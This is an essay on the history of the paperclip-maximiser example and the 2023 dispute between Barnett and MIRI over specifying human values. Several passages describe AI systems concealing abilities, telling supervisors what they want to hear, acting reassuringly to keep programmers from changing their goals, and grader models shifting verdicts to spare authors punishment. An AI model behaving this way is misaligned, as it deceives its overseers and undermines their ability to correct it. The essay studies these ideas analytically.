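Richard Rorty, in "The Historiography of Philosophy: Four Genres" (1984), accepted Skinner's rule for what he called historical reconstruction, which describes past thinkers in terms they would have recognised. He contrasted it with rational reconstruction, in which philosophers bring past thinkers into a present-day conversation, tell them what people have learned since, and ask what they should say now. Rorty thought philosophers should do both, but separately. A rational reconstruction can also show that a thinker was confused,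 so it isn't always a repair.

### The paperclips of 2003

The earliest mention anyone seems to have found is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. He wrote that hostile AIs disturbed him because he expected them to have none of the qualities under discussion except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this seems stupid to us only because of our full moral make-up.

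He didn't explain how such an AI would come to want paperclips. Elsewhere in the thread he gave AIXI-tl as an example of a system that would be extremely effective, permanently hostile and not conscious. AIXI-tl, the mathematically defined agent that one of Müller and Cannon's readers later brought up, tries to maximise an external reward, and no training process gives it a different goal. So the one specific design he mentioned is not an example of an inner alignment failure. He seems to have meant that a mind could be enormously capable and still lack everything else people value in minds.

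Bostrom presented *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) at a conference in Germany that summer. The paper uses paperclips twice. Bostrom first argues that artificial minds need not have human motives. A superintelligence might have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making paperclips, and would resist any attempt to change it. Later he imagines well-meaning programmers who "make a big mistake" when they design the AI's goals. The resulting superintelligence turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

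Bostrom didn't explain what the programmers were trying to do. They might have asked for paperclips without foreseeing the consequences, or aimed at something better and got paperclips by mistake. His paragraph is about failing to give a superintelligence the goal of philanthropy, which slightly supports the second reading. It ends with a warning to be careful what we wish for, which supports the first, though the warning comes right after a different example about a false utopia.

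Neither reading fits neatly into the modern distinction between outer and inner alignment. Bostrom recommended giving a superintelligence an explicit top goal because he thought it would not choose to change that goal. If designers write a system's goal directly, the system has no training objective that it could fail to adopt, although the designers can still write the wrong goal.

Yudkowsky sent his message almost five months before the conference, but Bostrom probably wrote his paper some time before he presented it, so we can't tell from the dates who thought of paperclips first. Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky on two other matters and credits nobody for the example. Even if Bostrom borrowed it, he could have used it to make a point of his own.

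Neither text describes an AI in charge of a paperclip factory. But in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described an AI that manages a factory and has the final goal of maximising the manufacture of paperclips, so the common version is a fair account of his 2014 example. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 book chapter about Bostrom, credits him with an AI whose task is to improve a factory's output, but then quotes the description of the consequences from the 2003 paper. The chapter is available on Bostrom's website, but that is only weak evidence that he accepts the description, since people often share things written about them without checking every sentence.

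### What Yudkowsky said later

Yudkowsky gave his fullest explanation in a podcast conversation, which appears in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). He recalled talking to someone who thought people shouldn't constrain machines smarter than themselves, because whatever those machines created would be very worthwhile. He replied that an AI might end up with a "randomly rolled utility function", a ranking of outcomes that nobody had picked, and that its top-ranked outcome might happen to be a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip.

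He objected to the factory version because he thought the first artificial general intelligence would come from a research laboratory trying to build one, not from a factory whose software unexpectedly becomes intelligent. He also thought the people in that laboratory wouldn't be foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips. He worried about the technical difficulty of getting an AI to have a particular goal, keep it and act on it in the real world.

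In December 2018 he wrote on Twitter that the example was about an "utter alignment failure", and again mentioned tiny molecular structures. In October 2022 he linked it to inner alignment and called the lesson people usually draw from it "false and not valuable". In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find his original message about an AI that escapes its makers' control and wants tiny molecules shaped like paperclips.

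| Text | How the AI comes to want paperclips | Main point of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's message, 2003 | No explanation | A very capable mind may have nothing else that people value |
| Bostrom, 2003 | Well-meaning programmers make a mistake | A superintelligence can have an arbitrary goal, and its makers may fail to give it a good one |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Its designers give it that goal to run a factory | Even a mundane goal can use up every available resource |
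| Yudkowsky to Harris, 2018 | At random, because it is hard to give an AI the goal its makers want | Smarter machines won't automatically create something worthwhile |
| Yudkowsky on Twitter, 2022 | Training produces a goal that its makers weren't aiming at | An AI may not adopt the objective it was supposed to learn |

Yudkowsky's later accounts agree that nobody asked for paperclips, but they differ on how specific the lesson was. The difficulty he described to Harris includes inner alignment, but also a mistake in the objective itself and a goal that changes after the AI starts to modify itself. He also remembered answering someone who had claimed that smarter machines would make something worthwhile. An AI that wanted only paperclips would be a counterexample to that claim even if its makers had asked for paperclips.

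Yudkowsky used paperclips in this broader way later in the same conversation. He imagined a powerful being called Omega offering humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it made. People would find very effective ways to make paperclips, and would remember to grow food and do scientific research so they could keep going. His point was that an AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be just as competent, however it came to want them.

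In a longer account, Yudkowsky explained what a paperclip maximiser is by describing a research team that trains an AI to do something like obey orders safely. The team fixes a series of visible problems, but some dangerous strategies survive because they are harder to see. The AI learns what its supervisors want to hear, conceals some of its abilities, and eventually acts on a goal that grew out of something as obscure as a counter for its reward signal. A molecule shaped like a paperclip might happen to satisfy that goal best.

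He can't have had all of that in mind in 2003, because the team uses TensorFlow, machine-learning software that Google released in 2015. The story could be a new instance of a type he had always meant, in Hirsch's terms, or a significance that the old example acquired once deep learning became the usual way to build AI. To decide, we need to know how broad the original type was.

The tiny molecules are also puzzling, because they appear in nearly everything Yudkowsky has said about the example since 2018, but the 2003 message mentions only ordinary paperclips. He may be remembering an earlier message, but a search of the Extropians archive and of another list that he founded found no mention of paperclips before March 2003. Or he may have combined two of his own examples, since in his 2006 essay (the one with the bug-eyed monsters) he asked whether an AI that valued human smiles would fill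 the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces.

### The idea before the name

The term "inner alignment" comes from "Risks from Learned Optimization", a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues about what happens when training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. Yudkowsky's conversation with Harris took place more than a year before the paper, so he didn't take his explanation from it. By 2016 he had also written about "optimization daemons", his name for optimisers that arise inside a system when some other process optimises it very hard. His example was the human minds that natural selection produced, which he and Soares later used in their book.

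The 2006 essay was written within three years of the mailing-list message. In it Yudkowsky told the story, probably a legend, of army researchers who trained a neural network to recognise camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did very well, but then someone noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. The network had learned to recognise the weather. The example about smiles works similarly. Designers train an AI to recognise happy faces, make what it has learned to recognise its goal, and find that it counts a microscopic smiley as a happy face.

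Yudkowsky distinguished such technical failures, where a system doesn't do what its designers think it will, from philosophical failures, where the designers are trying to build the wrong thing. His example of a philosophical failure was a programmer who sets out to make an AI that will impose communism, mistakenly believing this will make people happy. The factory AI would be closer to a philosophical failure, because its makers get the goal they asked for.

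This is good evidence that Yudkowsky was thinking long before 2019 about goals nobody chose, but poor evidence that he was thinking about *inner* alignment failures specifically. The tank network doesn't search for ways to achieve anything. The AI that makes smiley faces pursues the objective its designers installed, and that objective is wrong, so many researchers today would call this an outer alignment failure. His two categories divide the cases differently from the two in current use.

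Under Skinner's rule, we can therefore say that in 2003 Yudkowsky may have meant an AI whose goal its makers never intended, because he could have accepted that description then. We shouldn't say that he meant an inner alignment failure as opposed to an outer one unless someone finds evidence that he already drew that contrast. Even if he had the broader idea in 2003, he may have been using paperclips to express a different one.

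### From paperclips to squiggles

Editors of a shared reference entry on the Alignment Forum have nevertheless adopted the later explanation. By April 2023 they had given the entry its current title, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. A squiggle is a tiny molecular shape of no value to anyone, and the new name makes it harder to imagine that someone asked for them.

The editors added a historical note to the new version, which at first stated as fact that the originally intended lesson was about inner alignment. According to the edit history on the Alignment Forum, someone later changed this to "Yudkowsky has since stated" that it was. This is an improvement because readers can now see that the evidence is an author's testimony. The editors also revised their account of the origin, crediting first Bostrom's 2003 paper, then conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky,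 and then Yudkowsky's message to the mailing list.

The rest of the entry doesn't fit the new name very well. In a section on why people created the example, the editors list the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence but don't mention inner alignment. They still quote Bostrom's phrase about turning the Earth into paperclip factories.

Yudkowsky's own definition leaves out the origin of the goal as well. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, a separate encyclopedia entry, gave the agent a utility proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by how long each one lasts:

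U = k(t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)

Here tᵢ is the lifetime of the i-th paperclip and k is a positive constant, so one paperclip that lasts a century is worth as much as a hundred that last a year. The agent always chooses the action it expects to give the highest U. Yudkowsky used this example to illustrate why the agent would not change its own goal and why it would seek matter and energy. Both conclusions follow from the formula, regardless of who chose it.

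He used the example the same way in the list of statements that Caplan reprinted in 2016, where a paperclip maximiser kills people without hating them, because it has a use for their atoms. MIRI repeated that passage almost word for word, under the old name, on a web page written in 2024 or later. So the example has continued to illustrate instrumental convergence, even at the organisation whose founder says people misunderstand it.

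Some contributors to the entry objected to the renaming. One pointed out that a paperclip maximiser, as people usually understand it, is not an example of a squiggle maximiser. If the two started out as the same idea, the contributor said, that is "just etymology" and gives nobody a right to decide what the words mean now. Another thought the familiar story was a good introduction for beginners, although nobody believes it will happen exactly as told.

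The objection about etymology is right about present usage. "Nice" once meant foolish, but people who call a neighbour nice today are using the word correctly. The two stories also need different premises. In the factory story, the makers give an AI a goal they have not thought through. In the squiggle story, they can't reliably give it the goal they want, even if they have thought it through. Separate entries would have made this difference clearer than renaming the old entry did.

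But the objection doesn't affect the historical claim. If Yudkowsky never meant the factory, a critic who attributes it to him has made a mistake, even if everyone now uses the phrase that way. It also matters in practice which story people hear first, because someone who learns only about the factory may see that no laboratory would do anything so silly and wrongly conclude that there is nothing else to worry about.

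### Weighing an author's testimony

It matters how soon after writing a text the author explains it. Yudkowsky spoke to Harris fifteen years after his message to the mailing list, and commented on inner alignment almost twenty years after it. The 2006 essay doesn't explain the paperclips, but it may be a better guide to how he thought about AI goals in 2003 than anything he has said since. Explanations an author adds to the old text, as Yudkowsky did with the essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", deserve the same caution, because readers can easily take them for part of the original.

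Yudkowsky sometimes distinguishes his past views from his current ones, which makes his accounts of what he used to think somewhat more reliable. He told Harris that ten years earlier he would have put much more emphasis on AI improving itself, and that he changed his mind because of systems such as AlphaZero, which became superhuman at board games without redesigning themselves.

His testimony also has to fit what he wrote. He remembers answering someone who trusted smarter machines to make something worthwhile, and this fits the 2003 message well, since the message is about how little an AI might share with us apart from intelligence. He denies that he had an obedient factory AI in mind, which also fits, because he was writing about "hostile AIs". The message neither supports nor contradicts the claim about inner alignment.

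A denial is also easier to get right. Yudkowsky can deny the factory reading if he remembers only that he wasn't thinking about an AI that followed a foolish order, but to confirm that the lesson was inner alignment, he has to remember drawing a distinction that researchers didn't name until 2019. Skinner's rule adds weight to his denial but not to his positive account, because the denial is evidence that he would have rejected the factory description in 2003.

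We should be more careful when the meaning an author claims would escape a criticism. Suppose, using invented percentages, that an author who did mean something has a 90% chance of saying so later. An author who didn't mean it might have a 10% chance of claiming it if there is nothing to gain, but a 60% chance if the claim would remove an embarrassing objection. Someone who was 50% confident beforehand that the author meant it should, after hearing the claim, be 90% confident in the first case and 60% confident in the second, so convenient testimony can still be some evidence.

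Yudkowsky's account conveniently avoids the obvious objection to the factory story, that competent developers wouldn't give a superintelligence such an order, since he now says that this was never the story. He can't have been motivated in 2018 by the objection that modern chatbots understand requests too well to follow them in absurdly literal ways, because such chatbots didn't exist yet. That objection might have influenced his emphasis on inner alignment in 2022.

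In another respect, the account makes Yudkowsky's position harder to defend. If nobody chose the goal, he needs to explain why training would produce one that looks random to us, and "randomly rolled" invites Garfinkel's objection about airplane windows. Someone who only wanted to escape criticism would probably have chosen a meaning with fewer problems. So it seems reasonable to believe Yudkowsky when he says he didn't mean the factory, and probably also that he imagined a goal the AI's makers hadn't intended. The more specific claim about inner alignment looks like a later interpretation of his own example.

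We can't learn what Bostrom meant from any of this testimony. He published both the version with the programmers' mistake and the version with the factory, so critics can discuss either without asking anyone what he had in mind. The objection that no company would give a superintelligence an order like that is fair against the factory example. It does little to weaken the rest of Bostrom's book, where the AI that puts electrodes in its sponsor's brain has a goal that might have sounded quite sensible to the people who chose it.

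## The dispute over what MIRI said about specifying human values

In 2023 an argument began that went beyond Yudkowsky's paperclip example to what he and his colleagues at MIRI had been saying for years. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, a language model that gave sensible answers to most moral questions and usually did what its users intended. MIRI had long told stories about machines that grant a badly worded wish with horrible results, so some critics said that GPT-4 had proved MIRI wrong. MIRI's researchers replied that the critics had misunderstood the stories. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thought each side had part of the history wrong, and his post soon led to another dispute about whether he and MIRI had misread each other.

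Much of the argument was about which of these claims MIRI had made:

- The understanding claim: an advanced AI will not understand what people value.
- The specification claim: people will find it very hard to produce an explicit function that ranks outcomes as people would.
- The caring claim: an AI will not care about human values by default, even if it understands them.

The caring claim describes the kind of danger posed by a good con artist, who understands what his victims value but doesn't care about it. Badly drafted rules are a failure of specification, and a clerk who applies them conscientiously may still do harm.

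### Barnett's argument

Barnett granted that MIRI had never made the understanding claim and had always expected extra difficulty in getting an AI to care. But he remembered its researchers strongly emphasizing the value specification problem, and he thought their writings showed that they had considered specification hard too.

Barnett distinguished specifying human values from understanding them because people can *use* a specified function. If they had a function that gave the value of any outcome, they could in principle connect it to a machine that maximises whatever function it receives. An AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 generally did neither. Anyone could describe an outcome and read the model's evaluation of it. Barnett expected later models to judge outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person, and was willing to bet on it.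 He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, but he concluded that MIRI should consider alignment somewhat easier than it had before.

The argument has a historical premise, that MIRI thought such a function would be important and hard to get, and a premise about AI, that GPT-4 brought one closer. Someone could accept either premise and reject the other.

### The Outcome Pump

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007), one of the texts in dispute, describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that may reset time depending on what happens. The user chooses how likely a reset is for each outcome. If a coin toss has a 99% chance of a reset when it comes up heads and a 1% chance when it comes up tails, the odds shift from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general, an outcome with ordinary probability p and reset probability r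 has a final probability proportional to p(1 − r).

In the story, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you are in a wheelchair. The Pump doesn't take instructions in English, so you show it a photograph of her and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body high into the air.

Some invented numbers show why this happens. Suppose a normal rescue has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and, because it moves her only a short distance, a 1 in a billion chance of escaping a reset. The explosion has only a 1 in a million chance of happening, but it moves her much further, so it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping a reset. Multiplying the chances gives 10⁻¹² for the rescue and 10⁻¹⁰ for the explosion, so the Pump makes the explosion 100 times as likely. If you forbid explosions, she falls out of a window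 and breaks her neck. You would need to add your views on burns, trauma, the family dog and much else. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it includes "an entire human morality".

The story doesn't support the understanding claim, because the Pump has no mind. It can't illustrate the caring claim either, because the Pump always pursues exactly the function the user enters. The only thing that goes wrong is the function itself, so the story is an almost pure example of the specification problem, which supports Barnett.

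But Yudkowsky ended the essay with a different kind of genie, which shares all your standards of judgment and doesn't need a wish. Your values would have to be part of what such a genie wants, and MIRI now says this was the essay's point.

### The cauldron and the smiling faces

Soares and Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a scene from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. Soares used the scene in a 2017 talk at Google, which appears in MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. The broom's function gives 1 point if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Mickey's own function would also include −10 if the workshop floods, −1,000,000 if someone dies, and a great many other terms.

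Suppose one plan has a 99.9% chance of filling the cauldron and leaves the floor dry, while another has a 99.99% chance but is certain to flood the room. The broom scores the plans 0.999 and 0.9999, so it chooses the second. Mickey would score them 0.999 and about −9. Soares called the scene a "pretty realistic" fictional depiction of AI.

Barnett took this as evidence that MIRI had worried about specification. Bensinger answered that the example shows how hard it is, even for a small task, to define preferences that a machine could maximise without doing serious damage, and that the broom isn't supposed to be bad at English. His reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks the broom misunderstood Mickey, but it is an odd answer to Barnett because it comes close to restating the specification claim.

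Yudkowsky had used the same example at Stanford in May 2016. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, an abridged transcript of that talk, the first problem is that the robot's function "did not quite match our utility function". In the abstract on the talk's web page, *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016), Yudkowsky asks whether someone who could formally specify a very powerful agent's preferences could get it to move one strawberry onto a plate safely. The question's premise is that the agent will pursue whatever preferences people write down, and the open problem is what to write.

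Later in the talk, Yudkowsky imagined programmers who build an AI to produce smiles. At first it makes people happy. As it gets smarter, it proposes injecting them with heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for drugs. It then plans to alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates, realises that the programmers would object, and acts reassuringly so that they won't change its goal. Bensinger pointed out that this AI can talk with its programmers in English and knows what they want. He was right that the fable contradicts the understanding claim, but the programmers in it still choose the wrong thing to maximise and keep failing to fix it with patches.

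### The papers and reference pages

Soares (2015) argued in *The Value Learning Problem* that a machine could work out what its makers intended and have no motive to do it, just as people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. This is clear evidence that MIRI distinguished understanding what people intend from caring about it eight years before GPT-4.

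In a section of the same paper called "Valuable Goals Cannot Be Directly Specified", Soares discussed a proposal to train a system to recognise happy faces and voices, and then have a superintelligence produce as many of them as possible. He imagined scoring outcomes on the number, size and moral worth of human-shaped things that look happy. Only the number counts toward the goal, so the best way to achieve it is to make vast quantities of tiny animatronic dolls with no moral worth. He concluded that if value is as complex and fragile as Yudkowsky had argued, specifying it correctly by hand is "difficult if not impossible".

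The qualification "by hand" is important because Soares said the same about recognising cats in videos, a problem engineers had solved by training systems on examples. He hoped a machine could learn what to value in a similar way, but he listed several obstacles. One was that people might leave out examples that seemed too obvious to mention, such as dolls that only look happy.

GPT-4 had learned from so much human writing that it could have told the programmers what was wrong with the dolls. This was real progress on one of the obstacles Soares described, and it supports Barnett's premise about AI. It also vindicates Soares in a way, because he had recommended learning over writing rules by hand. Barnett similarly thought the complexity of value mainly shows that an AI has to learn our values.

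Barnett's best-known quotation from the final version of the paper, published in 2016, is weaker evidence than it looks. Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task. According to Bensinger, he meant finding the part of an AI's world-model that represents a person's preferences and connecting it to the AI's own goals. The 2015 text supports this reading, because Soares was describing rules that would take the operator's preferences from the model and change how the AI rates outcomes. The connection would also have to keep working if the AI switched from a simple model of its operator to modelling a cloud of atoms. A chatbot can answer moral questions well without solving these problems.

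Other documents from the period give Barnett more support. Taylor and other MIRI researchers (2016) named "the challenge of specifying the right kind of objective functions" as one of two major obstacles to alignment. Soares and Fallenstein gave value specification its own section in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. In a passage that Barnett quoted, they called writing out an operator's full intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks".

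These passages are hard to reconcile with Bensinger's statement in the exchange that he didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the problem. He said that in 2014 MIRI had reluctantly adopted "value specification" as a name for what would remain unsolved if people could already get an AI to maximise diamonds reliably, and that this had seemed a "smallish but nontrivial part of the problem". The contents page of Soares and Fallenstein fits that memory fairly well, since value specification takes up about two of the roughly eight pages on technical problems. So MIRI treated specification as hard and gave it its own section, but probably didn't see it as the main difficulty.

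The most contested passage comes from Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed. The page discusses a proposal by Stuart Russell's research group for an AI that starts uncertain about human preferences and tries to learn them. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) sums up MIRI's objection with the example of an AI that sincerely tries to satisfy us and covers the universe in paperclips of our favourite colour. According to the Arbital page, we would ideally want a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value, and having one "probably solves the whole problem". The page also says that by 2017 nobody had proposed a formal way to obtain such a function that survived immediate criticism.

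Barnett assumed, with some hesitation, that "the whole problem" meant an important part of the alignment problem. The sentence is about value identification, so the phrase probably refers to that. But the page shows that in 2017 its author considered the function desirable and still missing. Another Arbital page, on the complexity of value, supports Barnett more directly. According to that page, building a nice AI might not be especially hard if the right goal were very simple to encode, but "niceness requires a lot of work to specify".

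### Goals that programmers write

Both sides could find support in the same texts partly because people then imagined programmers writing an AI's goal directly, in which case the function they write is the goal. Soares told his audience at Google that "the AI system is its source code". Such an AI fails to care about something we value because somebody left it out of the function, so failing to specify a value and failing to make the AI care about it are the same mistake.

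The genie in Bensinger's essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013) follows its orders too well, though the title alone might suggest that it understands them and refuses to obey. Its programmers gave it a utility function before they fully understood human values, and it keeps maximising that function even after it becomes clever enough to understand those values perfectly. They cannot simply instruct it to become friendly later, because somebody would have to put the meaning of "friendly" into code.

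Barnett read the essay this way, and Bensinger mostly agreed, but added that some of its points now seemed false or confusingly written, such as the apparent assumption that anyone could give a powerful AI a hand-written function. Bensinger wrote the essay before he worked at MIRI, so it is limited evidence of the organisation's views.

The two failures can occur separately in training, because developers may reward the right behaviour and still produce a system that pursues a different goal. Soares had this possibility in mind by 2017. In the talk that MIRI published, he already used the comparison with evolution that later appeared in his book with Yudkowsky. He thought the most important part of the problem was being able to look inside a system and confirm that its internal targets matched the intended ones. MIRI's present emphasis on caring therefore predates GPT-4. But he also said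 that the critical work was "mostly" in designing a good process for learning values and in connecting its result properly to the AI's search for actions, which gives specification and caring about equal weight.

### Prediction and preference

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett in 2023 that MIRI had always been talking about what gets into an AI's preferences, not its predictions. He said that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what a human would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters because it increases how much developers have to get into the AI's preferences. He compared progress in prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need good bearings but was never impossible for lack of them.

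The distinction is as old as he says, or at least well over a decade old. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, drew it from David Hume's observation that statements about how the world is don't settle how it ought to be. An agent's goals contain information that its beliefs don't, so a very intelligent mind could prefer paperclips to a flourishing civilisation without being wrong about any fact.

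Barnett hadn't accused Yudkowsky of confusing prediction with preference, and his post said more than once that he was not attributing to MIRI the claim that AI would fail to understand human values. He answered that Yudkowsky seemed to be replying to a stock character who had made cruder arguments to him many times before. Yudkowsky's claim that MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about getting something into an AI's preferences is also too sweeping, because several of the texts treat writing the right function as a separate problem.

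Bensinger gave a reason to expect preferences to be harder to get right than beliefs. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry will fail at chemistry, and the same bad reasoning will probably cause it trouble elsewhere, but an AI with the wrong goals can still be excellent at chemistry. One reader objected that developers can penalise bad behaviour in training just as they penalise false predictions. Bensinger replied that such penalties wouldn't distinguish an AI that wants what the developers want from one that behaves well because it expects this to serve some other goal. This is again the problem of deceptive alignment, which GPT-4's answers to moral questions don't settle.

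Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 did so early, well before it could match people at science in general. In 2010, Yudkowsky had replied "Well said" to someone who wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. If AI learned to understand people only when it was already powerful enough to take over, nobody could use that understanding to make it safe. But GPT-4 understood people fairly well while it was still easy to control. Barnett guessed that this mistake about timing was part of why specifying human values had looked so hard.

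### What a good function would be worth

One reader tried to settle the dispute by restating both positions. Yudkowsky says human values are a small target, so an AI is unlikely to end up caring about them by chance. Barnett says the target is no longer small in the relevant sense, because a very short program can now tell a machine to ask GPT what is good. Barnett accepted this as a reasonably accurate summary.

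A critic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and that nobody thinks it solves anything. Bensinger had similarly asked what anyone gains by consulting an AI instead of a human. Barnett's defenders answered that a person on the phone would be too slow and would lack the context for the AI's decisions, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and have access to everything it was considering. The difference is real, but it helps only if the AI keeps consulting that part of itself honestly as it becomes more capable.

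They also disagreed about how accurate the function has to be. Barnett's standard was the judgment of an average person. He defended it by quoting Yudkowsky's later statement that he wasn't asking for AI with exactly the right values, only for AI that wouldn't kill literally everyone. But a powerful machine would search for the highest-scoring plan, which tests the function far more severely than ordinary questions do. If the function misjudges one plan in a million and the machine considers a billion plans, it will come across about 1,000 misjudged ones. If the function scores any of those above the best good plan, the machine will choose a misjudged plan. A reader who knows MIRI's views well described its position similarly, saying that people's answers to moral questions are a proxy for their values that would fail under hard optimisation.

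The texts don't make clear which standard MIRI had in mind. The standard on the Arbital page is "our true intended notion of value V in all its glory", which GPT-4 was nowhere near meeting. But the stories about mothers and cauldrons describe blunders that GPT-4 could recognise, as any ordinary adult would.

### The 2024 preface

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He wrote that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He said that the example isn't literally about an AI and that the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, roughly the length of their shortest complete description. This complexity matters to a larger argument about how much people need to get an AI to *want*.

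Most of this fits the essay as Yudkowsky wrote it in 2007. He wrote about the length of the message needed to describe all your judgments, and the Pump isn't an AI. But he also discussed genies with different levels of intelligence, and readers had good reason to apply the story to AI. One of them, reviewing Barnett's post, found it implausible to deny that the story is a parable about AI. In the preface, Yudkowsky corrects people who attributed the understanding claim to MIRI, but he doesn't say whether writing the function would be a serious problem in itself, so he leaves Barnett's argument unanswered. Barnett said he couldn't tell whether the preface was meant for him.

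The two men then argued in the comments below the essay. Barnett wrote that if people had a reliable function for the value of outcomes, the AI would only need to care about that function, which is easier to point to than the whole of human value. Yudkowsky answered that nobody can connect a function directly to an AI's desires. He said the function has to take some physical form, such as a person pressing a button, and a clever AI might drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett thought human supervisors, with help from other AI tools, could stay in control, partly because checking work tends to be easier than doing it. By then they were arguing about the future of AI, which quotations from 2007 or 2016 could not settle.

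Yudkowsky also complained that Barnett had called the story an outer alignment problem, a term that somebody else invented years later. Barnett said he was only using the term to label what the story depicts. That use is legitimate as long as nobody takes it as a report of what Yudkowsky was thinking in 2007.

Another reader defended the role of complexity with an analogy about meat grown from cultured cells. Suppose a cell line needs 500 genetic changes before it will produce good meat. Scientists with a file listing the changes would know what they want, but not how to get the changes into a cell. Similarly, developers can't learn from a good description of human values how to get those values into an AI.

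A critic of this defence pointed out that the complexity of our values hardly matters if developers have no influence over an AI's goals. Even a goal that takes only 30 bits to describe has about a one in a billion chance of turning up at random. Complexity makes a practical difference only if developers have *some* influence. If they could reliably fix 40 bits of an AI's goal, for example, they could give it the 30-bit goal but not one that takes a million bits. Barnett's short instruction to ask a model would then be valuable, provided that developers could get the AI to care about the model's honest answer and not about some way of tampering with it.

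About a year after his post, Barnett wrote that he stood by its content but had been "too careless with my language", and that people had misread it in a predictable direction. To restate one of his main ideas more clearly, he said that around 2015 many people who thought about AI safety expected developers to give a general AI a specific goal, which it would pursue rigidly to some disastrous extreme. Instead, language models usually do what their users mean.

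This version is easier to understand, but it is a different argument, as he more or less acknowledged. It is about how AI systems behave rather than whether anyone can write down a function. It also attributes the mistake to a whole community, and a passage from Soares or Yudkowsky can't establish what a community believed. Soares had even allowed for such good behaviour in the notes to his 2017 talk, where he wrote that an AI might learn to do what people mean for as long as this served its objective, and that nobody had a way to ensure it would continue.

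### Evidence from later models

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer evidence about whether models apply human judgments reliably is mixed. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that a model can be reliable without thinking like a person. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make on specially altered pictures, yet they can still be reliable enough for practical use. But the essay also says that if a smarter-than-human AI has strange drives, relying on it to turn down opportunities for power is extremely dangerous. A classifier's mistakes do limited damage when nobody is searching for them, but a powerful planner might search for them very hard.

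Anthropic's experiment with models that grade transcripts is more troubling for Barnett's proposal. The models usually gave whichever verdict they believed would spare the author punishment, and if the transcripts were comparable, at least 71 of every 100 verdicts depended on the threat. Many people would also change a verdict to protect someone, so the models may be imitating human judgment accurately. This is still a serious fault in a model meant to measure the value of an outcome, because the score should depend on the outcome and not on the score's consequences for someone.

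The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 study of Claude Mythos 5 points to a different weakness. When researchers asked the model separately, it often described the attack as harmful, as most people would, but it attacked anyway. Barnett can fairly say that the right judgment was available to anyone who asked, though MIRI can fairly reply that it didn't control what the model did. Developers could try to close this gap by having a second model review every action before it happens, which is close to the use Barnett had in mind. But the reviewer would need to give the same verdict whatever was at stake, which the models in Anthropic's experiment did not do.

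## How to tell legitimate repair from rescue of a conclusion

Barnett restated his argument about GPT-4 a year after making it, and Yudkowsky added a preface to his essay on wishes seventeen years after writing it. Such changes can clarify a view, but if the reasons for a conclusion keep changing while the conclusion stays the same, a reader may suspect that the reasons never mattered much. Around 2020, a sceptic in a forum discussion raised this suspicion about the whole case for AI risk. The sceptic had studied the main arguments and thought that good ones should need only refinement. Many of the later arguments looked new, so the sceptic asked why researchers would shift to them if the old ones were sound.

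Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, had already named this pattern "justification drift", in which a community's reasons for being interested in AI change but its level of interest doesn't. He compared it to a car's check-engine light, because it may indicate motivated reasoning. He thought people had reasons to stay interested that had little to do with evidence, since AI is fun to talk about and a surprising answer to what matters most. They also couldn't count on outsiders to correct them, because sceptical experts rarely wrote detailed rebuttals and other doubters were afraid of sounding ignorant. Nor does anyone get quick feedback on attempts to influence the distant future.

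A check-engine light can also come on because of a loose fuel cap, and defenders had several innocent explanations to offer.

### Why the arguments changed

Ofer, the forum user who restated instrumental convergence for deep RL, told the sceptic that the arguments people discuss change in any active field. Ofer said that if a researcher writes about inner alignment, which Bostrom didn't discuss in 2014, that is hardly evidence that Bostrom's arguments were unsound. The sceptic accepted this example, because inner alignment splits the old problem of matching an AI's goals to ours into two parts. But the sceptic couldn't see how one scenario in Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like", in which humanity goes out "with a whimper", fit into Bostrom's book. That scenario supports a similar conclusion with a different argument, so it doesn't refine anything Bostrom wrote.

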